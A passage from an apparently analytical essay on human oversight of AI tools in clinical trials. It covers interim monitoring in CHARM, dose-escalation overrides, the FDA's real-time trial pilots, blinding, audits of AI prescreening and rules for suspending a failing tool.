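| March 2000 | 76 | 123 | 0.0007 | Below 0.0001 |
| July 2000 | 133 | 198 | 0.0002 | Below 0.0001 |
| March 2001 | 260 | 339 | 0.0006 | Below 0.001 (crossed) |
| August 2001 | 387 | 474 | 0.00103 | Below 0.001 |
| February 2002 | 556 | 631 | 0.009 | Below 0.001 |
| August 2002 | 682 | 756 | 0.015 | Below 0.001 |
| Final (follow-up to March 2003) | 886 | 945 | 0.055 | – |

In March 2001 the results crossed the boundary, with a hazard ratio of 0.76, or a 24% lower death rate on candesartan. The committee voted unanimously to continue. In two of the three trials, the difference in deaths did not reach even the usual 5% level. Many cardiovascular deaths and heart failure hospitalisations, which made up the main endpoint of each trial, had not yet been adjudicated. Follow-up was short for a drug that patients would take for years. No earlier trial had shown that candesartan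 or a similar drug prolonged life in heart failure, and there was some sign of the opposite in a small pilot trial. The members also knew that trials stopped early for benefit tend to overestimate the benefit, because results are most likely to cross a boundary when chance has made the drug look better than it is.

The final reduction in deaths was 9% (95% confidence interval 0% to 17%), which narrowly missed statistical significance. An automatic rule would have ended the programme two years earlier with an estimated reduction of 24%. Continuing also produced a clear result on the main endpoint, which occurred in 30.2% of patients on candesartan and 34.5% on placebo (p < 0.0001).

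The account comes from the committee members and their data analyst, so it is not an independent judgement of their decision. But the death counts support their decision to continue the trial. Between the March 2001 analysis and the end of follow-up, another 626 patients died on candesartan and 606 on placebo. More patients on candesartan were still alive in March 2001 and therefore at risk, but there is little sign in these figures that continuing led to more deaths in the placebo group. It may have led to some hospital admissions in that group that candesartan would have prevented.

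Faster adjudication, perhaps with AI, could have removed one of the committee's reasons for waiting, but it would not have lengthened the follow-up or supplied evidence from other trials. A model given only the data on deaths in CHARM would have lacked most of the information the committee used to decide.

Applied Clinical Trials describes a similar reversal in a trial of tifacogin, a drug for severe sepsis. At an interim analysis of 722 patients, survival was 10 percentage points higher on the drug than on placebo. The committee recommended continuing, and after 1,754 patients the drug showed no effect on deaths.

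Two successes do not show how often committees are right to continue a trial. When a committee follows the boundary and stops, nobody learns what the full trial would have found. Researchers therefore cannot count correct and harmful overrides the way they can in endpoint adjudication, where a panel can review the same file again.

Committees also sometimes recommend stopping for reasons the formal boundary does not cover. ALLHAT, a large blood pressure trial, stopped one treatment group early because of outcomes other than its primary endpoint. In a JAMA editorial, Pocock (2005) agreed with critics that some reports of trials stopped early had not documented the planned analysis and boundary. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether a committee followed its rule or overruled it, which they need to know to judge the result.

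### A model proposes a dose and a committee can choose a lower one

Many early cancer trials treat a few participants at a low dose and then decide whether to raise it for the next group. In a model-based design, a statistical model estimates each dose's risk of causing a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect that the protocol defines as too severe. The model updates these estimates after each group and proposes the next dose.

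A common safeguard is an overdose limit. For example, the protocol may define a toxicity rate above 33% as excessive and bar any dose with more than a 0.25 probability of exceeding that rate. The table applies this limit to a single dose, assuming that every toxicity rate was equally likely before the trial.

| Participants with a dose-limiting toxicity | Observed rate | Probability that the true rate is above 33% | Dose |
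|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0.20 | Allowed |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 0.60 | Barred |
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 0.27 | Barred |
| 1 of 9 | 11% | 0.11 | Allowed |

With no toxicities in three participants, the probability is 0.67⁴, or 0.20. The limit bars the dose after one toxicity in six participants, even though the observed rate is 17%, because with so few people the true rate could well be much higher. Real models also use results from other doses, so a toxicity at 20 mg raises the estimated risk at 40 mg.

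Suppose three participants take 20 mg with no dose-limiting toxicity, and the model proposes 40 mg for the next group. One participant's liver results worsened in week five, but the model does not include them because the protocol counts only toxicities in the first four weeks. The safety committee knows about the liver results and keeps the next group at 20 mg.

Protocols typically let the committee choose a lower dose than the model proposes but not one that the overdose limit rules out. This rule restricts the committee by the direction of its disagreement with the model, whereas the biopsy tool's rule restricted pathologists by the size of theirs. Restricting by direction makes sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other. But a committee that is always cautious gives more participants a dose too weak to help them and may recommend too low a dose for later trials.

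Choosing a lower dose does not invalidate the model's later estimates, as long as they include results at the dose participants actually received. The committee should also record why it disagreed with the model. In this example, a note about the liver results could lead the sponsor to extend the period over which it counts toxicities, which would help more than repeating the same override for every group.

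### What AI does in the FDA's real-time trials

The two real-time trials that the FDA announced in April 2026 use AI for a more modest task than choosing a dose or stopping a trial. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and two US cancer centres are taking part. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer, and its hospitals were still being finalised at the time of the announcement.

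HealthDay's *FDA Moves to Real-Time Clinical Trial Patient Monitoring, Faster Drug Review* (2026) reports that in TRAVERSE, Paradigm Health's AI-powered platform captures data from patients' health records and other sources and reports them to the FDA. The agency agreed with each sponsor on the criteria for reporting signals. RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* reports that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, gave fever, hospitalisation and a shrinking tumour as examples of what regulators could see. By April, the agency had received and validated signals from TRAVERSE. This shows that the transmission works, but not yet that it has improved anyone's decisions.

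In Schell's *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania, one of the participating centres, explains that staff usually copy data from the patient's record into a separate system, the sponsor combines the data from all the hospitals, and the FDA receives them last. In a real-time trial, the data can go out as soon as staff enter them in the record.

Those slower steps also give people time to find mistakes. Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, say they have often seen raw data give an inaccurate picture, sometimes because of errors in collection. If the platform misread a scan report as showing a larger tumour, the FDA might see the error before the sponsor could correct it.

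The announcement describes no procedure for acting on a signal. An investigator can stop a participant's treatment, the sponsor can pause the trial, and the FDA has the legal power to put it on hold. But these powers do not establish who should respond first or how quickly. The announcement also gives no figures on how often people corrected or rejected what the platform reported.

### The proposed AI pilot

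The larger pilot would bring AI closer to trial decisions. FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) lists possible uses including dose escalation, safety monitoring, adaptive designs and earlier decisions to move from phase 1 to phase 2. These uses are still proposals, whereas TRAVERSE is already sending data.

The FDA also asks how to measure agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions. High agreement would be reassuring but hard to interpret, since a model that always reached the committee's conclusion could save time without improving the decision. Disagreements are more informative, but a trial can follow only one recommendation at each point, so nobody sees what would have happened under the other. In its request, the FDA asks about safety, transparency and fairness, but not about blinding, monitoring committees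 or who could override a model.

The FDA planned to choose the participants in August 2026 but did not appear to have announced any by early October. Makary and Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, both left soon after the April announcement, and Schell reports that no one new was championing the initiative by June. The agency has started a different programme to speed up early research. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, describes it as a partnership between drugmakers and research institutions.

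Industry and academic groups asked the FDA to clarify the pilot's aims and set up a governance structure with specific metrics and goals, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. ACRO (2026), the trade association for companies that run trials for sponsors, made the most detailed proposals on oversight. It wants a mandatory human decision and prespecified rules when AI supports dose escalation. It also wants stronger validation and independent checks for uses that affect dosing or eligibility.

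For each decision on whether to continue developing a drug, ACRO recommends recording five things at the time:

- the evidence that the reviewers considered
- the model's output
- the human reviewer's assessment
- the decision
- the reasons for it

This is a good proposal because it would make both overrides and acceptances visible. It would work better if it also required reviewers to record an assessment before seeing the model's output, which is not on ACRO's list. ACRO also warns against treating a faster decision as a better one. ACRO's members have a commercial interest in the pilot, and ACRO asks the FDA to let them take part directly.

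The US Chamber of Commerce is more concerned about the burden on companies. Delaney, writing for the Chamber, urges the FDA to build on existing frameworks and avoid duplicate obligations. Existing rules require validation and clear responsibility, but they don't specify who should act on a live signal, so some new procedure seems necessary.

Unlearn's *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early-phase trials* (2026) proposes using AI to predict how each participant would have done on the standard treatment, and using these predictions as a benchmark for the drug's effect alongside the planned analysis. This could help in a small trial with no comparison group. But if the predictions were too pessimistic, the drug would look better than it was, and a committee that saw only the benchmark would have little chance of noticing.

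### More alerts and changing odds

An AI system that looks for safety signals can give a committee more alerts than it can handle. A system that compares 40 types of side effect between the treatment groups every month, and raises an alert whenever a difference reaches the 5% significance level, will raise two false alerts a month on average even if the drug is harmless. ACRO wants the pilot to measure both missed signals and excessive alerts. The pilot would also time each step from the event to data entry, coding, review and action. These timings would be useful because AI might shorten the first steps without shortening the wait for a physician.

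CHARM had a simpler system, in which the committee received a monthly safety report and any member could call a meeting about a concern. If nobody did, the statistician confirmed in writing that the trial should continue. An AI system could flag particular results in these reports for members, as long as they could still see the rest of the data.

AI could also influence randomisation if the allocation ratio is not fixed. In response-adaptive randomisation, the ratio changes as results come in, so that more participants receive the treatment that seems to be doing better. A committee can limit how far the ratio moves or return it to one to one.

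Changing the assignment ratio can create a false effect if the participants change during the trial. Suppose a drug does nothing, and 20% of early participants improve whichever treatment they receive. Later participants are healthier, and 40% of them improve. The trial first assigns 100 people to each group. The drug happens to look promising on another measure, so the model assigns the next 160 people to the drug and only 40 to the comparison.

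| | Drug | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Early participants who improved | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Later participants who improved | 64 of 160 | 16 of 40 |
| Total | 84 of 260 (32%) | 36 of 140 (26%) |

The totals suggest a benefit of more than 6 percentage points, although the two groups did equally well in each period. Statisticians can avoid this error by comparing participants within periods, but to do so they need a record of every change to the ratio, including any the committee made when it overruled the model.

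### Oversight without breaking the blind

To judge whether a model's recommendation is sensible, someone often has to compare results between the treatment groups. But a sponsor that sees those results can bias the trial. If the drug is doing badly on the main endpoint but well on another, the sponsor may be tempted to switch endpoints. For a drug that does nothing, choosing the better of two unrelated endpoints after seeing the results raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to almost 10%. A sponsor could also change the entry criteria or push some hospitals to recruit faster, perhaps without recognising its own motive.

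The power to override a model on the basis of unblinded results should therefore belong to people who do not run the trial. In CHARM, the sponsor sent the data to an independent analyst, who added the treatment codes and prepared the reports. Only he and the committee saw results by group. The reports called the groups A and B until the second interim analysis, when the committee chose to find out which was candesartan. Sponsor representatives attended separate open sessions about the trial's progress, and from the fourth analysis the trial's executive committee received a report that combined both groups.

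Combined results can still reveal how well a new drug is working. Suppose half the participants receive the new drug and half receive a standard treatment known to help about 20% of patients. If a live display shows that 40% of all participants have improved, the sponsor can work out that the rate on the new drug is about 60%. A display updated daily would let the sponsor follow that estimate throughout the trial.

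The draft ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs and the FDA's guidance on monitoring committees both keep comparative interim results away from people who run the trial. E20 focuses on changes the sponsor has planned in advance and how they affect the reliability of the result, while the FDA's guidance puts more weight on the committee's independence and its freedom to use judgement when results cross a boundary. A trial that uses AI to adapt its design would need both a planned rule and a committee able to depart from it.

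In real-time trials, the FDA also sees interim data. Tobolowsky and Valentine ask how the agency can discuss a signal with a sponsor that is supposed to stay blinded. They also point out that the agency's role would be similar to a monitoring committee's, with no clear rule for resolving disagreements between them. The FDA might, for example, want to pause a trial over six cases of liver injury while the committee, having reviewed the files, thinks four had another cause. A sensible first step would be for the FDA to send such signals to the committee instead of the sponsor, unless participants need urgent protection.

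This may matter little in TRAVERSE and STREAM-SCLC, since early cancer trials often have no blinding. It will matter more if the FDA achieves its aim of running real-time trials in every phase. Critics cited by Schell worry about pressure to react to immature signals. CHARM's hazard ratio for death was 0.63 after one year and 0.91 at the end, so regulators following the trial in real time would have seen a much stronger effect than the final one.

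An AI system that analyses unblinded data should be treated like CHARM's independent analyst, with its output going only to the committee. The sponsor also needs to control access to the system's logs and alerts, because even an alert labelled "more deaths in group B" can reveal too much. If the model fails during the trial, the engineers who repair it should work for the independent analysis group, or use data without treatment codes.

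## Measuring whether oversight works, and suspending a tool that fails

Eligibility and endpoint decisions can be checked by a second reading of the same file, unlike most decisions to stop a trial. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers replace, is easier to collect but is a poor measure of oversight.

### Two tools with the same override rate

In this invented example, reviewers check 1,000 outputs from each of two tools and override 2% of them.

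| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 20 | 100 |
| Correct overrides | 18 | 15 |
| Harmful overrides | 2 | 5 |
| Errors after review | 4 | 90 |

Tool A makes few errors, and its reviewer catches almost all of them. Tool B is wrong five times as often, and its reviewer misses 85 of its 100 errors. A sponsor who tracked only the override rate could not tell the two tools apart.

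High override rates are just as ambiguous. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites reviews in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The alerts may have been mostly irrelevant, or the clinicians may have stopped reading them, so some researchers judge afterward whether individual overrides were appropriate. A falling rate is ambiguous too. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that overrides fell from 87.64% to 33.29% after its researchers introduced a scoring system for the AI's confidence, and presents this as a substantial improvement. But the rate would also have fallen if clinicians had become more deferential.

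*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spent and reviews of individual cases.

### Better measures of review

The sponsor needs separate counts of correct and harmful overrides, the two quantities in the first section's net-gain formula. To get them, it needs an independent panel to decide a sample of cases, including cases where the reviewer accepted the AI's output. If reviewers also read some cases without the AI's output, the sponsor can compare the accuracy of the AI alone, the reviewers alone and the reviewers with AI.

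How well a tool appears to work can depend on what it is compared with. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study from outside clinical trials, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. With the AI, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so their accuracy was 26 percentage points higher than when they worked alone.

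The clinicians did much less well when compared with the AI alone. They rejected the AI's recommendation in 104 of the 499 cases where their first diagnosis differed from it, and were right in only 33 of those 104. In another 33 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis and the AI's were both right, but the clinician then switched to a wrong one. Based on the published counts, at most 38 overrides were correct and at least 33 were harmful, so human review added at most 5 correct diagnoses in 1,300 and may have reduced accuracy. A log that recorded overrides only when the reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's would have missed those 33 switches.

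Overrides also differ in importance. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians who checked consultation results rated how clinically significant their own edits were. A trial could ask its reviewers to do the same, so that fixing a date in a summary counts less than reversing an eligibility decision.

Time per case is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too fast. A reviewer who approves a 40-page file in 12 seconds has not read it. Longer times don't show that the reviewer read the file, since 12 minutes may include a phone call. Sponsors could use very short times to choose which approvals to check again.

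The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors for them to find, which can also keep them alert. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents in programming tasks, distinguishes how careful participants thought they had been, what they did to check the work, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect. Only the last measures whether the oversight succeeded. Some tasks had no defect, some had an obvious one and some had a silent one. Trials could copy this mix, because measuring harmful overrides requires files with correct AI outputs.

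Planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If an adjudicator catches 21 of 30 planted errors, her estimated rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 85%. That is precise enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to rank two conscientious adjudicators.

### Auditing records that nobody reviewed

None of these measures covers cases that the AI decides alone. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes that security teams keep every automatically handled case for later audit and periodically review a sample. The proposal is untested, but the same approach suits prescreening.

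Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 records and excludes 9,500. Staff review the 500 it flags and find that 400 of those patients are eligible. An auditor then reads 300 of the excluded records, chosen at random, and finds no errors.

A tool with a small error rate could easily produce this result by luck. If a fraction *p* of the exclusions are wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the one-sided upper 95% confidence limit. Dividing 3 by the number of records audited gives approximately the same limit. One per cent of 9,500 is 95 patients, so the system may have found only 400 of 495 eligible patients, a sensitivity of 81%.

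| Excluded records audited, no errors found | Upper limit on wrong exclusions | Most patients missed | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 95 | 81% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 48 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 93% |
| 1,350 | 0.2% | 21 | 95% |

One error among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, or 150 missed patients, and lower the minimum sensitivity to 73%. A sponsor who wants to claim 95% sensitivity should therefore expect to review well over a thousand charts. This may still be worthwhile, since it is about a seventh of the work of reading every excluded record.

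The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every eligible patient. If she catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1.25% and sensitivity could be as low as 77%. She may also check less carefully if she knows that the tool has rejected everyone on her list. Mixing in records that the tool accepted and hiding its decisions would help, much as the physicians in the consultation study did not know whether an AI system or a human clinician had seen the patient.

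### Sampling more from high-risk groups

A simple random sample may contain very few records from the group in which errors are most likely. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 exclusions were for missing information, and 4% of those 500 were wrong. A random audit of 300 exclusions would include about 16 of those 500, and about half the time none of the 16 would be wrong.

The sponsor could instead audit 150 of the 500 and 150 of the other 9,000. If the auditor finds six errors in the first group and none in the second, each error represents about 3.3 patients (500 ÷ 150), so the estimate is 20 missed patients. Applying the raw rate of 6 in 300 to all 9,500 exclusions, without weighting, would give 190.

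This design makes the estimate for the other records less precise. If a sample of 150 from those 9,000 records contains no errors, the upper limit on their error rate is 2%, or 180 patients. Oversampling is good for finding out whether a particular clinic, language or rare disease has a problem, but it requires more records in total if the sponsor also wants a precise estimate of overall sensitivity.

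*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, used a similar method. It grouped cases by AI system and by whether an initial rating had marked the error as potentially unsafe, then sampled within each group with known probabilities. It stored the sample list and the random seeds, the numbers that let someone else draw the same sample. A trial should do the same, because otherwise a sponsor could quietly draw a second sample if the first looked bad.

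In endpoint adjudication, the sample should also cover both treatment groups, but detecting a difference in error rates between them requires many files. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate in one group from 10% in the other, a sponsor would need to audit about 430 files per group. In the PARADISE-MI test, Auto-MACE made only 752 confident decisions in both groups together, so even having humans review all of them would not quite have been enough.

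### A record of each decision

Audits depend on knowing what the AI system and the reviewer each had in front of them. This is an invented record for one suspected heart attack:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | File 0417, second version, 14 documents |
| Model version | Classifier 1.3, instructions 7 |
| AI output | Heart attack |
| Confidence | 93% |
| Reviewer | Adjudicator 07 |
| Time | Opened 14:02, closed 14:09 |
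| Reason | Troponin did not rise or fall; laboratory report, page 6 |
| Final decision | No heart attack |

If the adjudicator judges the file before seeing the AI's output, the record should also include her first answer. The file version matters because hospitals often send documents late, and an AI verdict that looks wrong may have been reasonable before the second troponin result arrived.

The model's instructions need a version number because rewording them can change a language model's output even when the model stays the same. Published studies often omit these details. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports of medical trials and found that only 17 fully described the system's version and 20 gave its standing instructions.

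A log of endpoint decisions can reveal which treatment a patient received, even if it contains no treatment codes. If an adjudicator writes "breathless, probably from the study drug", readers can guess the patient's group. Reviewers could choose reasons from the endpoint definition instead of writing freely, and trial staff could redact the stored documents in the same way as the adjudication file. An independent statistician would hold the treatment codes separately and be the only person to link them to the log. Sponsor staff who maintain the tool could see totals for the whole trial, but not override or escalation rates by group. Prescreening logs are simpler to handle because the trial has not yet assigned anyone to a treatment.

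### When to suspend a tool

The sponsor should set the limits for suspending the tool before the trial starts. Otherwise, people who depend on the tool will be deciding how many errors are too many when stopping it is most inconvenient. EMA similarly advised PathAI to set a minimum performance level for its biopsy tool.

Suppose an auditor reads 100 excluded records each month. The sponsor considers the tool acceptable if 0.5% of exclusions are wrong and unacceptable if 3% are. In the earlier example, a 3% error rate would mean 285 missed patients, or about 42% of those eligible.

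| Rule | Suspends an acceptable tool, in one month | Suspends an acceptable tool, within a year | Suspends an unacceptable tool, in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more errors | 9% | 68% | 81% |
| Three or more errors | 1% | 16% | 58% |

The stricter rule would probably suspend a good tool at some point in the year, while the looser one often lets a bad tool run for another month. A sensible compromise is to audit more records immediately after two errors and suspend the tool after three.

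Some faults should stop the tool the first time they occur. Examples are an unannounced change of model, outputs attached to the wrong patient, and a log that reveals treatment assignments.

It should be easier to halt a tool than to restart it. An investigator should be able to stop a prescreening tool at her own hospital, and the sponsor should be able to stop it at every hospital. The chair of the clinical events committee could have the power to return all endpoint files to human review. If an independent statistician sees more errors in one treatment group, her reason for stopping the tool may reveal how the trial is going. She could tell the sponsor to suspend the tool and give her reason only to the data monitoring committee. Restarting a tool should require the sponsor's written approval and a new test on files that include the kind it failed on.

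Suspending a tool is realistic only if people can take over its work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) reports that many air traffic control organisations keep basic backup systems that can land every aircraft safely when the main ones fail. In a trial, the equivalent is trained staff with time available. If PARADISE-MI had used Auto-MACE for the decisions the tool was confident about and then suspended it, the adjudication committee's workload would have risen about 2.4 times. A sponsor that had let most of its adjudicators go would be under strong pressure to keep using a faulty tool.

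### Redoing past decisions

After a tool is suspended, someone has to decide which of its earlier decisions to repeat. It is safest to repeat all those made since the last audit that could have detected the fault, because the fault may have begun long before anyone noticed it. If the log shows that errors began with a particular model version, the sponsor can repeat only the decisions made since that version came into use.

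For prescreening, reviewers should prioritize the rejected patients, since investigators have already checked the accepted ones. For endpoints, the committee should repeat both "event" and "no event" decisions, because repeating only the "no event" decisions can add events but never remove any. The adjudicators should not see the earlier verdicts, and the sponsor should choose the files before anyone compares the results by treatment group. The request also needs care, since an instruction to re-read every file that mentions breathlessness could reveal a side effect of the drug.

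Some consequences of a tool's errors are permanent. If the tool helped enroll an ineligible patient, the investigator can stop her treatment if it is unsafe but cannot undo the doses she has already received, and the standard analysis still counts her in her assigned group. A patient whom the tool wrongly rejected may have started another treatment, and she cannot join once recruitment closes. Endpoint decisions are the easiest to correct as long as the documents still exist, but the data monitoring committee may already have given advice based on the wrong counts and should receive corrected ones promptly.

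Audits of prescreening are most valuable in the first weeks of a trial because lost recruitment is hard to recover. An audit at the end can measure the loss, but by then it is too late to enroll the patients who were missed.

### Repeating the analysis without the AI's decisions

A sponsor can also test how much the trial's result depends on the AI, most obviously by recalculating it without the events that the AI confirmed alone, but the recalculated result is easy to misread.

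Suppose 400 of 5,000 participants on a drug have an event, compared with 470 of 5,000 in the comparison group. The risk ratio is 0.85 and the p-value is about 0.01. If the AI confirmed 60% of the events in each group, removing those events leaves 160 and 188. The risk ratio is still 0.85, but the p-value rises to about 0.13 because the second analysis has fewer events, not because the AI distorted the result. Readers should therefore compare the two risk ratios, not whether each result is statistically significant.

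A more informative analysis replaces AI decisions with human ones where an audit has provided them, or calculates how many AI errors would overturn the result. In this example, 15 more events in the drug group would make the result non-significant if the comparison group gained none. If the AI had rejected 300 suspected events in the drug group, 15 missed events would be 5% of those, and an audit of 60 files that found no errors would just about rule out a rate that high. The sponsor can therefore work out before the trial how large an audit it needs to defend the result.

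For prescreening, the sponsor can compare the drug's effect between participants the AI found and participants the staff found. A difference might mean that the two methods recruit different kinds of patients. This comparison cannot show how the drug would have worked in people both methods missed.

### What studies have to report, and what they do report

Three guidelines list what researchers should disclose about clinical AI. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). CONSORT-AI covers published results (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use.

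| Guideline | Human–AI interaction | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | People's role in handling the input, expertise they need, how outputs will affect decisions | Plans to find and analyse errors, or a reason for having none |
| CONSORT-AI | The same points as they happened, plus any departure from the planned way of deciding | Results of the error analysis, or a reason for not doing one |
| DECIDE-AI | Users' agreement with the AI, cases where they departed from its advice and why, changes of mind | Significant errors, their rate, causes and possible effects on care |

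DECIDE-AI is the only one of the three with an item on how often users disagree with the AI. A trial could follow CONSORT-AI closely and still not publish an override rate, let alone separate correct overrides from harmful ones.

CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI also apply to trials in which AI is part of the treatment or care being tested. A drug trial that uses AI only to find patients or classify heart attacks seems to fall outside them. Under the general CONSORT and SPIRIT guidelines, it would still have to describe how it assessed its outcomes, and its protocol should cover blinding, the adjudication committee and any audits. Neither guideline requires reporting the AI's version or error rate. Sponsors of such trials could voluntarily report the items in the AI guidelines, along with how many times people overrode the AI.

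Reviews from other areas of medicine suggest that few researchers collect those counts. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies that compared AI support with usual care or other software. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it, and only two had specified safety outcomes in advance. Of the six studies in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025), two assessed agreement between clinicians and the AI, and none stated whether any errors had occurred. The 19 papers reviewed in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (2025) reported about 30% of DECIDE-AI's AI-specific items on average, and none reported the items on safety and errors.

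Reports of randomised trials describe how the AI's output was used somewhat better than they examine its errors. In the review by Ko and colleagues, all 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, but only 27 of the full set of 74 reports fully covered errors. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered errors no better than the rest. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) also lists error analysis among the three main gaps in both protocols and published results, so many researchers may never have planned an error analysis.

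Even research on how clinicians use AI rarely measures whether they resist bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies. Eight measured agreement with the AI, and seven measured how often or how far clinicians changed their decisions after seeing its advice. Only two measured agreement specifically when the AI was wrong, and only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings.
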